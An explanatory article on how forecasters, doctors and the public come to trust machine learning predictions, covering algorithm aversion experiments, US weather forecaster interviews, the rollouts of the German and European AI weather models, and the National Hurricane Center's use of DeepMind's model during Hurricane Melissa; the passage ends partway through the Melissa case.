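# How practitioners come to trust or distrust machine learning forecasts in high-stakes work

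## What trust and reliance mean, and how to tell whether they are justified

A farmer plans to spread fertiliser tomorrow. The past week has been dry, the sky is clear, and based on her experience of the season, she would go ahead. The forecast on her phone gives a 30% chance of heavy rain, which would wash the fertiliser off the field. She can wait and pay her hired hands for an idle day, or she can go by her own judgment and risk losing the fertiliser.

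Many people now face decisions of this kind at work. Machine learning systems are computer programs that find patterns in past data and use them to predict new cases. They produce weather forecasts, harvest estimates, warnings about patients and readings of medical images. A person usually still makes the decision, so a system's usefulness depends on what people do with it as well as on its accuracy. For example, an accurate rain forecast saves no fertiliser if farmers ignore it. Psychologists and engineers studied this problem in autopilots, factory controllers and simple statistical formulas long before machine learning became common, and most of the concepts come from that work.

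### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" covers both what people think of a tool and what they do with it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as a person's expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is what the person does with the tool's output, whether they follow it, adjust it, ignore it or stop consulting it. Lee and See connect the two through a sequence taken from social psychology: beliefs about the tool shape trust, trust shapes an intention to use the tool, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. A doctor may think highly of a diagnostic program but never open it because she has four minutes for each patient. Another may doubt the program but follow it because her hospital wants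 a written reason for every departure from it. Researchers therefore cannot infer use from a survey that finds high trust, or trust from heavy use.

Trust is justified to the extent that it matches what the tool can do, and Lee and See point out that it can fail to match in other ways besides being too high or too low overall. Trust can be too coarse, so that a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust, as when a forecaster trusts a model's rainfall forecast for ten days ahead as much as its forecast for tomorrow. Trust can also be too general. A model may be good at temperature and poor at thunderstorms, or good in most weather and poor in the rare situation at hand, and a user with a single opinion of the whole model will sometimes trust it too much and sometimes too little.

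Lee and See sort the information on which people base their trust into performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). They also report that trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. This seems especially relevant to machine learning, since users can inspect little of a large model. Much of what a farmer or a doctor knows about such a system is the part of its record they have seen, and if that is only a few cases, new ones can quickly change how reliable the system looks.

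Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for reliance that goes wrong. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation or using it too little. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people who remain in it, which can lead to both misuse and disuse. Lee and See give an example of misuse from the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. When its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is from paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

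Later researchers mostly speak of over-reliance and under-reliance. For a single piece of advice, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The user follows it | The user rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance, if the user could have known better | Appropriate reliance |

Under the condition in the lower left cell, a user who had no means of detecting an error was unlucky rather than too reliant on the system. Researchers call it automation bias when a user has other evidence available but accepts an automated suggestion that contradicts it, or misses something because the system failed to flag it.

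One row of the table is also not enough to judge a user. Suppose a program answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor alone would get 80 right. If she always follows the program, she gets 90 right. If she overrules it in 15 cases, correcting 5 of its 10 errors but rejecting 10 of its correct answers, she gets 85 right. She has then caught half of the program's errors but done worse than if she had always followed it. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the program improves accuracy only if the user is right in more than half of the cases in which she does it.

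### How far advice moves a judgment

Many predictions are numbers, and users rarely take or leave a number whole. Experimenters therefore ask for a first judgment, show the advice, and ask for a final judgment. The weight of advice is

(final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment).

If an analyst first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 120, she has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

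When the adviser is one randomly chosen person, averaging the two judgments generally gives the best accuracy, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that, in earlier research, people typically moved only 30–35% of the way toward the advice and lost accuracy as a result. An adviser who is more accurate than the user should get more weight. If their errors are unbiased and independent of each other, the best weight is the user's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances, so an adviser whose typical error is half the user's should get a weight of 0.8. But independence is a strong assumption, because a forecaster and a model that both work from the same faulty observation will share its error, which no weighting can remove.

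The measure has limited use outside the laboratory because it requires a judgment the user made before seeing the advice, and most working forecasters see the model's output first. It also measures only how far the user moved toward the advice, so a weight of 0.5 may be far too low for one tool and far too high for another.

### Two benchmarks for a rational user

Judging whether a reaction is excessive requires some idea of what a sensible reaction would be. Probability theory provides one when a user learns about a service by watching it succeed and fail. Suppose a forecasting service is either good, and right 80% of the time, or mediocre, and right 60% of the time, and a new user considers the two equally likely. Then she sees it miss. A miss is twice as likely from a mediocre service (40%) as from a good one (20%), so the probability that the service is good drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Each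 hit raises that probability, but has a smaller effect than a miss, multiplying the odds that the service is good by 80/60, or 4/3. After nine hits and one miss, the odds are (4/3)⁹ × 1/2, or about 6.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 87%.

So a sharp loss of confidence after one early miss can be rational, but it doesn't necessarily justify abandoning the service. Before the miss, the user could expect the service to be right 70% of the time (halfway between 80% and 60%), and afterward she should expect about 67%. If her own guesses are right 60% of the time, she should still follow the service. The order of hits and misses doesn't change the final estimate, but it can affect whether she reaches it, because a user who gives up after a miss on the first day never sees the nine hits.

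The other benchmark concerns warnings. Let C be the cost of protecting oneself, L the loss that protection avoids, and p the probability of that loss without protection. Protection always costs C, and going without it costs pL on average, so protection is cheaper on average whenever p exceeds C/L. Suppose the farmer loses 10 if she waits a day and 50 if it rains after she spreads her fertiliser. Her threshold is 10/50, or 20%, so she should wait when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. If it rains on 30 of 100 such days, waiting every time costs her 1,000 and spreading every time costs her 1,500. Waiting therefore saves her 500, even though 70 of the days are dry.

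Weather services have long known this rule. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, written for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Palmer and Richardson (2014) describe a user whose protection costs a tenth of the potential loss and who should therefore act on any probability above 0.1. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the United States weather agency NOAA, gives the same threshold and concludes that users with much to lose should act even on a small chance of harm. Such users are right to heed alarms near the threshold, even though most of those alarms will be false.

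The rule holds only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often the event happens. If it rains on only 10% of the days for which the forecast gives a 30% chance, waiting costs the farmer 10 and saves an average of 5. Laugesen and colleagues (2023), who study streamflow forecasts, also criticize the usual cost-loss method for covering only yes-or-no decisions and for assuming that users care about the average result and not about risk. That assumption may fail for farmers. One who would go hungry after losing 50 has good reason to wait at a 15% chance of rain, and one with no cash for an idle day may be unable to wait at 40%.

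Together, the two benchmarks also indicate how much a false alarm should count against a service. One false alarm at a modest stated probability is weak evidence, but a run of them should count for much more. Suppose the farmer thinks it equally likely that days with a 30% forecast bring rain 30% of the time or only 15% of the time. Her estimate of the chance of rain is then 22.5%, just above her threshold. One dry day lowers it only to 21.8%, because dry days are common under either hypothesis, so she should still wait the next time the forecast is 30%. Four dry days in a row bring her estimate just under 20%, and ten bring it below 17%.

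Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and note that designers often set a warning's trigger without regard to how rare the condition is. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a condition, and an alarm catches 9 of them but also sounds for 5% of the others. It will sound for 9 sick patients and about 50 healthy ones, so roughly five of every six alarms are false, even though the detector is fairly good by the usual standards. Whether staff should answer the alarms depends not only on the share that are false, but also on how much work a check takes and how much harm a missed case does.

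### Experiments on algorithm aversion

Simple statistical formulas have long predicted outcomes more accurately than human judges. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 comparisons in 1954 and found that the formulas did better, and a later analysis of 136 studies put their average advantage at about 10%. Many professionals still preferred their own judgment. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed that this is partly because people forgive a human error more readily than the same error by an algorithm. They tested this explanation in five studies.

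In Study 1, 361 participants in a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer. They read the application files of real business students and predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how each turned out; another saw a statistical model's forecasts and the results; another made their own forecasts and saw the model's beside them; and a control group skipped the practice. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each chosen forecast that fell within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

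*An example data analysis*, an online tutorial that reanalyzes the original data, reports that 59 of 91 people in the control group chose the model, as did 57 of the 90 who had seen only their own results. Among those who had seen the model's results, 23 of 90 chose it, and among those who had seen both, 21 of 90. Seeing the model's results thus cut the share of people who chose it from about two thirds to about a quarter. Yet the model was more accurate than the participants. Its average error in the paid round was about 22 percentiles, compared with 27 for theirs, and choosing it would have earned people $1.78 on average instead of $1.38.

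The pattern held in a different task, ranking American states by their number of air passengers, where the participants' errors were nearly twice the model's. It also held when the alternative to the model was another person's forecasts, so people's pride in their own forecasts cannot be the whole explanation. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model and the human perform saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. The evidence was weakest in the smaller of the two airline studies, where the effect among people who had seen the model do better was small enough to be chance, but the effect was clear in the replication, which had 1,036 participants.

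These people were partly learning how accurate the model was. Control participants in the larger airline study expected it to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6. Those who had watched it perform expected about 15, which was still too high but closer. Their mistake was in how they compared the model with the human forecaster. Confidence in the model fell in every study that varied whether people saw it perform, while confidence in the human, who made larger errors, fell significantly in only one of them. When people rated the two as equally good, most bet on the human.

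Participants in these studies had to accept the model's forecasts whole or do without them. Professionals can usually amend a forecast, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were much more likely to use a model when they could do so. The researchers asked 288 laboratory participants to predict high school students' scores on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could not change the forecasts, 32% chose to use the model, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second study, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles respectively. People seem to have wanted some control over the forecasts,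 but to have cared little how much.

Accuracy improved too, because people who would otherwise have used their own worse forecasts now stayed close to the model's. In a third study, participants chose a method again after learning how far their first forecasts had missed. Those who then adjusted the model within the 10-point limit had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely and 24.5 for those who worked alone. Because participants chose their own method, these differences may partly reflect who chose each one. But participants who were randomly offered the limited option also did better than those offered free adjustment.

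A tight limit on adjustments helps when the user has no information that the model lacks, as with these participants, who saw the same facts about each student as the model did. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that large adjustments may improve a forecast when the forecaster has important information of her own, as a meteorologist does when radar shows that a model has misplaced a storm. They also found that people who saw the model's figure before forming a view ended up an average of 8 percentiles from it, compared with 19 for those who forecast without seeing it.

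### Experiments on algorithm appreciation

Logg and colleagues studied a similar-sounding question and found the opposite. They gave people identical advice and varied only its label. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, read that either an algorithm or a group of earlier participants had estimated 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. The weight of advice was 0.45 when the estimate was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. The corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 0.38 and 0.26 even for predictions of whether one stranger would find another attractive. The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to prefer the human advice.

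Appreciation in this sense is a preference for one label over another, and people who show it can still rely too little on the algorithm. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people. By the reasoning about weights above, they should have given their own guess almost no weight, but they moved only about a third of the way toward the algorithm's estimate.

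The findings are compatible because the teams made different comparisons. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Neither had Dietvorst's control group, and about two thirds of that group chose the model in the first study. The teams also differed in what they offered as the alternative to the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without any feedback, 88% of participants preferred the algorithm to another participant's estimate, but only 66% preferred it to their own. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore attachment to one's own opinion, which also lowers the weight people give to human advice. The disagreement is also partly about what "algorithm aversion" means. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, a working paper, notes that some authors apply the term to any basic disapproval of algorithms, while Dietvorst's work concerns what people do after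 experience with one. The term is more useful in the narrower sense of avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the alternative.

Neither set of experiments settles how professionals behave, because most participants were students or online workers with a few dollars at stake and no reputation to lose. The best evidence here on experts is one experiment in which Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 lay people on forecasts of political and business events. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when given algorithmic advice they forecast less accurately than the lay people did. But four questions put to 70 people are weak evidence for a general rule about experts, and the professionals also differed from the lay people, who were recruited online, in age, sex and much else.

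### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers use three main methods to study trust and reliance at work. Interviews and surveys collect people's reasons, such as what a forecaster checks before she overrides a model, or which failure led staff on a ward to ignore its alarms. They capture trust better than reliance, since people may misjudge how often they follow a tool and may remember one striking failure better than many routine successes. Usage logs record behaviour over months, such as the fall in farmers' use of a forecast service after false alarms. However, they do not show what users would have decided without the tool, and a farmer who stops opening a forecast may be getting it from a neighbour. Randomized experiments can isolate the effect of the advice, because chance alone decides who receives it. Researchers can also plant errors in them, for example by showing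 radiologists wrong suggestions and counting how many accept them. Experiments are usually less realistic, though, since a radiologist in a test knows that no patient will suffer from her answer, and she may meet more errors in an afternoon than the software would make in a month. With any of these methods, judging whether reliance was appropriate also requires a record of what turned out to be true, which is late, disputed or missing for many medical cases and some forecasts.

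## US weather forecasters judging new machine learning guidance

On a day when severe thunderstorms are possible, a forecaster in a local office of the National Weather Service (NWS), the US government's weather agency, compares radar and other observations with the output of many computer models. Forecasters call this output guidance because it informs the official forecast. The long-established models are physics-based. They use equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere will change from its current state. The forecaster decides how much to trust each model. Forecasters also have sole authority to issue the agency's watches and warnings, as Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024) note in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML*.

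In *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues asked 16 forecasters to recall a recent severe weather event that was hard to forecast and explain how they chose what to look at. Several said they had far more information than they had time to use. One praised a web page from the Storm Prediction Center, the National Weather Service's centre for severe storms, because it puts the main measurements in one place. Another sometimes tries a new tool only after the event, to see whether it would have helped. A new machine learning tool is therefore one more thing to look at on a busy shift, and forecasters may ignore it without deciding that it is bad.

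Forecasters' trust in a model depends heavily on how well they know it. One forecaster described building a mental library of which model does best in which weather pattern. Another keeps going back to a favourite model, knowing its weaknesses and adjusting for them. This can be sensible even if the favourite is not the most accurate model. If a model is always three degrees too warm in a certain valley, a forecaster who knows this can subtract three degrees, but she can't correct a newer model's smaller errors until she has learned where they occur.

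### What made two prototype tools seem trustworthy

Cains and colleagues then showed each forecaster one of two prototype tools, neither in operational use. Nine forecasters saw a tool that predicts the probabilities that a thunderstorm will be a supercell (a long-lived storm with a rotating updraft), part of a line of storms, or disorganized. Each form brings different hazards. The other seven saw a tool that predicts the probability of hail at least an inch across. Both tools forecast up to 36 hours ahead by applying machine learning to the output of physics-based models.

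The forecasters read a short description of the tool and rated it from 0 ("can't be trusted at all") to 10 ("completely trustworthy"). They then read descriptions of six features of the tool, thinking aloud, and sorted each by whether it raised, lowered or did not affect their trust. Finally, they rated the tool again.

The forecasters' first ratings ranged from 2 to 8. Three of the seven who saw the hail tool declined to give a first rating because they knew too little about the tool. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. The table shows how many forecasters put each feature in each category (the counts for training add up to only 14).

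| Information about the tool | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Performance on past weather | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Developers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm tool) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison of output from two physics-based models (storm tool) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Input variables (hail tool) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
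| Comparison with the Storm Prediction Center's forecast (hail tool) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Performance scores helped almost all the forecasters, but only if they could interpret them. Two said they had too little information to interpret the scores. Another correctly concluded from the scores that the hail tool did well at low probabilities, but then doubted that conclusion because guidance usually does badly in that range.

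How a tool was trained affected how much forecasters trusted it. Developers had trained the storm tool on images that people labelled by hand. Some forecasters found this human involvement reassuring, but others pointed out that experts often disagree about a storm's type, so the labels would contain errors. Forecasters also wanted to know whether the training data covered their own region, and one trusted the storm tool less because its data seemed to span too short a period to cover seasonal differences. Two others lost some trust when they learned that developers had trained it on output from one physics-based model and then applied it to another.

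The interactive display was the only feature that raised every viewer's trust. It let forecasters step through the prediction hour by hour, over a simulated radar picture, and check whether the storms developed as they would expect. This check quickly catches implausible predictions, but a tool that always matched forecasters' expectations would never improve their forecasts. It therefore matters more how forecasters respond when the tool disagrees with them. One forecaster noticed an unexpectedly high supercell probability behind the leading line of storms and wanted to look at the inputs to find out why. That seems the right response, because the cause could be either an error in the tool or something the forecaster had missed.

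The rise in the ratings is hard to interpret because nearly everything the forecasters read was favourable. The tools' developers supplied the material, although they took no part in the interviews or the analysis. No forecaster saw a version of a tool with poor scores, so the study can't show whether forecasters would have trusted a bad tool less.

### What forecasters wanted to test for themselves

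Forecasters who raised their rating of a tool were not necessarily ready to use it. One raised the hail tool's rating from 2 to 8 but still would not completely trust it without personal experience, because machine learning can produce spurious results. Another said using a tool once or twice would not be enough. In a survey before the interviews, at least half of the forecasters considered it essential to compare a tool with observations, to know how it fails, and to see which inputs led to a given output. Most also thought it essential to examine its predictions for past cases while learning to use it. They wanted to learn the tool before the storm season, because they would have no time to do so on the day of a severe event.

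A forecaster's own experience is a slow way to measure accuracy. Take the two services from the previous section, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. A forecaster who starts with no idea which one she has would need roughly 30 cases, on average, to become 95% sure that she has the better one. If her office had five days of severe hail a year, that would take six years. A developer can score the tool on hundreds of past events at once, so a forecaster who ignores those scores until she has seen the tool work gives up strong evidence.

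A forecaster needs more than the tool's average score, which would hide a fault such as putting storms on the wrong side of a mountain range near her office. She can find a fault like that from a few cases if she looks at the whole map and not only at whether the forecast was right. With an archive of the tool's past predictions for her area, she could do much of this in an afternoon.

### The AI label, and fears about jobs

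Wirz and colleagues studied what forecasters think of artificial intelligence and machine learning (AI/ML) in general. They combined the 16 interviews above, held from October 2021 to May 2022, with 13 more about a tool for predicting coastal fog, held from December 2022 to July 2023. Their study shares those 16 interviews with the one above, so the two are not independent checks on each other.

The researchers randomly assigned 17 of the 29 forecasters to materials that described the tool as AI/ML, and the other 12 to materials that called it "new guidance". At the end of the interview, they told the 12 that some people would consider the tool AI/ML and asked whether this changed their view. None said it made them think less of the tool. Several said they cared only about how well it performed and whether it helped with their work. Some became more interested. One forecaster said they would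 probably assume a tool was better if it used machine learning, but admitted this was probably the wrong way to think.

Those answers come from 12 people describing their own reactions, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of the two randomized groups. Cains and colleagues compared the groups in the 16 severe weather interviews and found no meaningful difference in how forecasters assessed the tools. But only ten forecasters had seen the label and six had not, so the comparison could have detected only a very large effect. The materials without the label also named the technique, a convolutional neural network, and several forecasters recognized it as AI. A strong aversion to the label is unlikely among these forecasters, but the interviews can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

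The forecasters cared which term was used. Only one of the 29 found "artificial intelligence" more meaningful for their work than "machine learning". Some associated "artificial intelligence" with films and news stories about robots, and "machine learning" with scientific conferences.

The forecasters' knowledge of machine learning varied widely. One did not know which products used it, while two had worked with it in graduate school. Others had read papers or tried experimental tools at the Hazardous Weather Testbed, where forecasters evaluate new products alongside researchers. Some had mistaken ideas that could lead them to trust the tools too much. Several believed that machine learning tools keep learning from their errors, but developers usually retrain a model only occasionally. A forecaster who believes this may expect an error to go away by itself when it will recur.

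No one interviewed opposed the use of AI in forecasting, but Wirz and colleagues warn that opponents may have declined to be interviewed or kept quiet in front of researchers. Many who were open to it had reservations, especially about rare and extreme weather, which is scarce in training data. One forecaster who had used machine learning for a master's degree feared that people would come to trust such tools and then apply them to conditions outside their training data. For extremes, this forecaster would rather trust a physics-based model. In Lee and See's terms, the forecaster worried that people's trust would be too general.

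Some forecasters feared that AI would take their jobs or remove them from the forecasting process, and others had heard colleagues express this fear. Many expected to spend less time studying guidance and more time explaining forecasts to emergency managers, the Coast Guard and the public. Wirz and colleagues conclude from what forecasters said that their commitment to protecting life and property outweighs their fear of replacement. Interviews can't show whether that fear makes forecasters quicker to overrule a model on shift.

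Forecasters' views seemed to shift over the two years. In the earlier interviews, they mostly talked about what AI might do one day. In the later ones, they described more hands-on experience and more reservations, though about as many were highly supportive. Some of the apparent change may come from interviewing different people. The later group forecast fog on the coasts, while most of the earlier group worked in the central and southern United States.

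### Trial periods for global AI models

The interviews ended in July 2023, before weather services put global AI models into operation. As a next step, Cains and colleagues propose comparing what forecasters said in the interviews with what they do in real operations.

The newer models do much more than the prototypes. They learn from past weather how one state of the whole atmosphere leads to the next, and can produce a ten-day global forecast in minutes. *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026) dates the first significant contact between national meteorology and the AI groups of large technology companies to 2022, when NVIDIA, Huawei and Google DeepMind created such models. Weather services have since built their own or, like the US National Hurricane Center, adopted one developed elsewhere.

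The German weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst, introduced its machine learning model in a way close to what the American forecasters had asked for, giving its own forecasters six months with the model before relying on it. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) report in *AICON* that the model began running around the clock on 2 September 2025 and became fully operational on 2 March 2026. In between, forecasters compared it almost daily with ICON, the service's physics-based model, and with other systems, so that they could learn its properties, build trust in it and give the developers their criticism.

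The German forecasters found AICON about as good as ICON for rain, temperature, wind and pressure, and useful in daily work. They also found that it predicted rain along weather fronts better than rain from thunderstorms, sometimes exaggerated the influence of mountains, and tended to predict too little wind when winds were strong. Measurements support the finding about wind. When Typhoon Sinlaku intensified in April 2026, ICON underestimated its strength, and AICON underestimated it more.

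The forecasters mainly examined predictions for Germany and central Europe up to three days ahead, and their approval should not carry over to longer forecasts. After about 72 hours, AICON begins to produce unrealistically heavy rain at isolated points along coastlines. Göcke and colleagues give no figures from the forecasters' evaluation, so it is unclear how much anyone's opinion changed or how often forecasters followed the model once it was operational.

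AICON's steadiness is a strength, but it could attract too much trust. Göcke and colleagues measured how much successive forecasts for the same moment vary, using an index that adds up every change that takes the forecast further from the eventual outcome. AICON was steadier than ICON, and they suggest that forecasters may find a steady model more trustworthy. This is plausible, since most forecasters in the American interviews wanted to see how guidance changes from run to run. But a model that predicted the average April wind every day would score a perfect zero on the index. AICON is far better than that, but it produces smoother forecasts and underpredicts strong winds, so several similar forecasts in a row are not good evidence that a storm will be mild.

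This smoothness comes partly from how developers train such models. They usually penalize the squared error at each point on the map. A model that predicts an intense storm in slightly the wrong place is penalized both for predicting rain where none fell and for missing the rain that did fall. It can reduce this penalty by spreading weaker rain over a wider area. Training a model to forecast many steps ahead increases the smoothing, because a storm's position becomes less certain with time. The German developers avoided such training to keep more fine detail, accepting somewhat worse average scores at longer range.

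The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies forecasts to national weather services, accepted a different compromise between detail and average scores. It ran its model, AIFS, four times a day from October 2023 and published the forecasts, then made the model operational on 25 February 2025. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues report in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) that the updated model gains 12 to 24 hours of forecast skill over the centre's physics-based model in the medium range, so its forecast for six days ahead is roughly as good as the physics-based model's for five or five and a half.

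Moldovan and colleagues argue that such scores are not enough to build trust, because forecasters also want a model to handle particular weather events and produce physically plausible maps. An earlier version of AIFS often predicted negative rainfall, an error that any forecaster would notice. The developers added a final step that prevents negative values, and the model also became better at telling wet days from dry ones.

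AIFS's developers also present two case studies beside the average scores. In January 2025 a snowstorm broke records along the US Gulf Coast, with no clear precedent in the training data. AIFS predicted it ten days ahead, earlier than the physics-based model. Days later, both models predicted extreme rain in Queensland, Australia, with more than 300 mm in 24 hours in some places. These cases partly answer the American forecasters' doubts about extremes, because they show that a machine learning model can predict an event unlike those it learned from. They don't show how often it does so, because the developers chose the cases and both were successes. In the scores for 2023, AIFS predicted rain above 10 mm too rarely and did worse than the physics-based model at those amounts. Forecasters would learn more about how a model fails from a few of its worst forecasts.

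### The public's view

Most of the public has had no comparable chance to judge these models. In 2026 the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, published a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* reports that 11% were very confident in machine learning forecasts, compared with 30% for traditional ones. The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports that about 80% would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts and about 40% with potential AI forecasts. TechRadar gives higher figures, 87.7% and 49.4%, but a similar gap.

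Much of the gap may reflect uncertainty rather than rejection. About 78% of respondents thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, and about 45% expected AI forecasts to be. But about a fifth did not know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with less than 1% for physics-based ones, the agency reports in *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*. Among those who gave an opinion, about 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate. Edward Pope, who led the research, calls the public's attitude "rational scepticism", given that people have little direct evidence to go on. The three American forecasters who at first declined to rate the hail tool were in much the same position. They then spent part of a long interview studying its design and scores, whereas the survey asked people about AI forecasts, which most had never knowingly used.

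The survey also measures trust in a forecasting method, but most people rely on the agency that issues the forecast. After the Met Office issued a red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, its follow-up survey found that 96% of people in the area knew of the warning and 97% of those took action. Few of them would have known which models the forecasters had consulted. Official warnings in Germany are now based partly on AICON's predictions, so people there may already be relying on an AI model they would hesitate to trust if asked.

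## The US National Hurricane Center and Google DeepMind's model

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center in Miami, part of the National Weather Service, have used an AI model on live storms for two hurricane seasons. While a storm is active, the forecaster on duty issues an official forecast every six hours, with a written discussion that often names the models used. After the season, the centre scores its own forecasts and the models' against what happened. Researchers can therefore compare how much forecasters relied on the model with how accurate it was.

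### From testing to operational use

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced the model in June 2025. Wallace Hogsett, then the centre's science and operations officer, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the centre spent 2024 and 2025 learning how this and other new AI models behaved and building trust in them. The centre tested the models with outside partners before using any for operational decisions, and forecasters began to use them as guidance during the 2025 season. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, call this the first season in which the centre used AI models in real-time operations. They add that some of the models did not reliably reach forecasters in time.

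A physics-based hurricane model needs a fine grid to calculate what happens in a storm's core. DeepMind's model instead learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). It can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute. Its grid points are 28 km apart, a spacing meteorologists had thought too coarse for predicting a hurricane's strength. Its developers say they do not yet fully understand why it does so well.

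Forecasters can't follow how the model reaches its forecasts either. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, calls AI models "a black box to a forecaster" in Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025). The forecasters therefore had to depend mainly on performance, one of the three grounds for trust that Lee and See list.

In 2025 the model supplied forecasts in sets of 50, called ensembles. Each forecast is a member of its ensemble, and a wide spread among the members means the outcome is uncertain. Forecasters look at the share of members that predict an event and at the ensemble mean, the average of all the members. For 2026 DeepMind raised the number of members to as many as 1,000 to catch unlikely but dangerous outcomes.

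The model itself also changes when Google releases a new version. It does not learn from its mistakes on the fly, although *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), from the Miami television station Local 10, says it does. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Google updated the part of the model that tracks hurricanes, and that the forecasts seemed to get better afterward. A forecaster's experience with the old version may therefore be a poor guide to the new one.

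### How the centre scores a forecast

Each official forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its strongest sustained wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Track error is the distance between the predicted position and the position analysts settle on after the storm. Intensity error is the difference between the predicted and actual wind speed, in knots.

Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so the centre also calculates skill, which compares a forecast's error with that of a simple baseline:

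skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error.

The baseline for track forecasts uses only the storm's recent motion and the paths of past storms, with no information about the surrounding atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, its average error two days ahead was 190.6 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 km). The official forecast's average error was 53.4 nautical miles, which gives it a skill of 72%.

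The centre also measures how consistent each forecast is with the previous one. Cangialosi and colleagues explain that consistency gives people a more stable basis for planning.

### Hurricane Melissa

When Melissa formed in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025, the models disagreed about its path. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025) reports that some physics-based models, including the American GFS, forecast that the storm would move northeast, while others forecast that it would stall or drift west. The next day, the center traced the disagreement to the storm's structure. Westerly winds high in the atmosphere turned Melissa north or northeast in models where it grew deep and upright, but it moved more to the northwest in models where it stayed shallow and tilted. On both days the official track ran between DeepMind's ensemble mean and HCCA, a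 consensus that combines several models and corrects for their past errors.

On 23 October, five days before landfall, forecaster Philippe Papin wrote that DeepMind's mean had "abruptly shifted" from the northeast side of the models' tracks to the southwest side. He moved the official track only slightly south, blending DeepMind's mean with HCCA. The discussions don't support Michigan Public's suggestion that DeepMind's model had the path right a week before landfall.

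The model's forecasts of the storm's strength were steadier. Hurricanes fall into five categories by wind speed. The centre forecasts winds in steps of 5 knots, so 135 knots is the top of Category 4 and 140 knots is the bottom of Category 5. The table covers six of Papin's discussions: *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), *Number 13*, *Number 14*, *Number 17*, *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025) and *Number 22*.

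| Time of forecast (Miami) | DeepMind's 50 members | Official peak wind |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October, 5 pm | All reach Category 3 or higher | 125 knots |
| 24 October, 11 am | All reach Category 4 or higher | 130 knots |
| 24 October, 5 pm | Most reach Category 5 | 135 knots |
| 25 October, 11 am | About 40 reach Category 5 | 135 knots |
| 25 October, 5 pm | About 40 reach Category 5 | 140 knots |
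| 26 October, 5 pm | 48 reach Category 5 | 140 knots |

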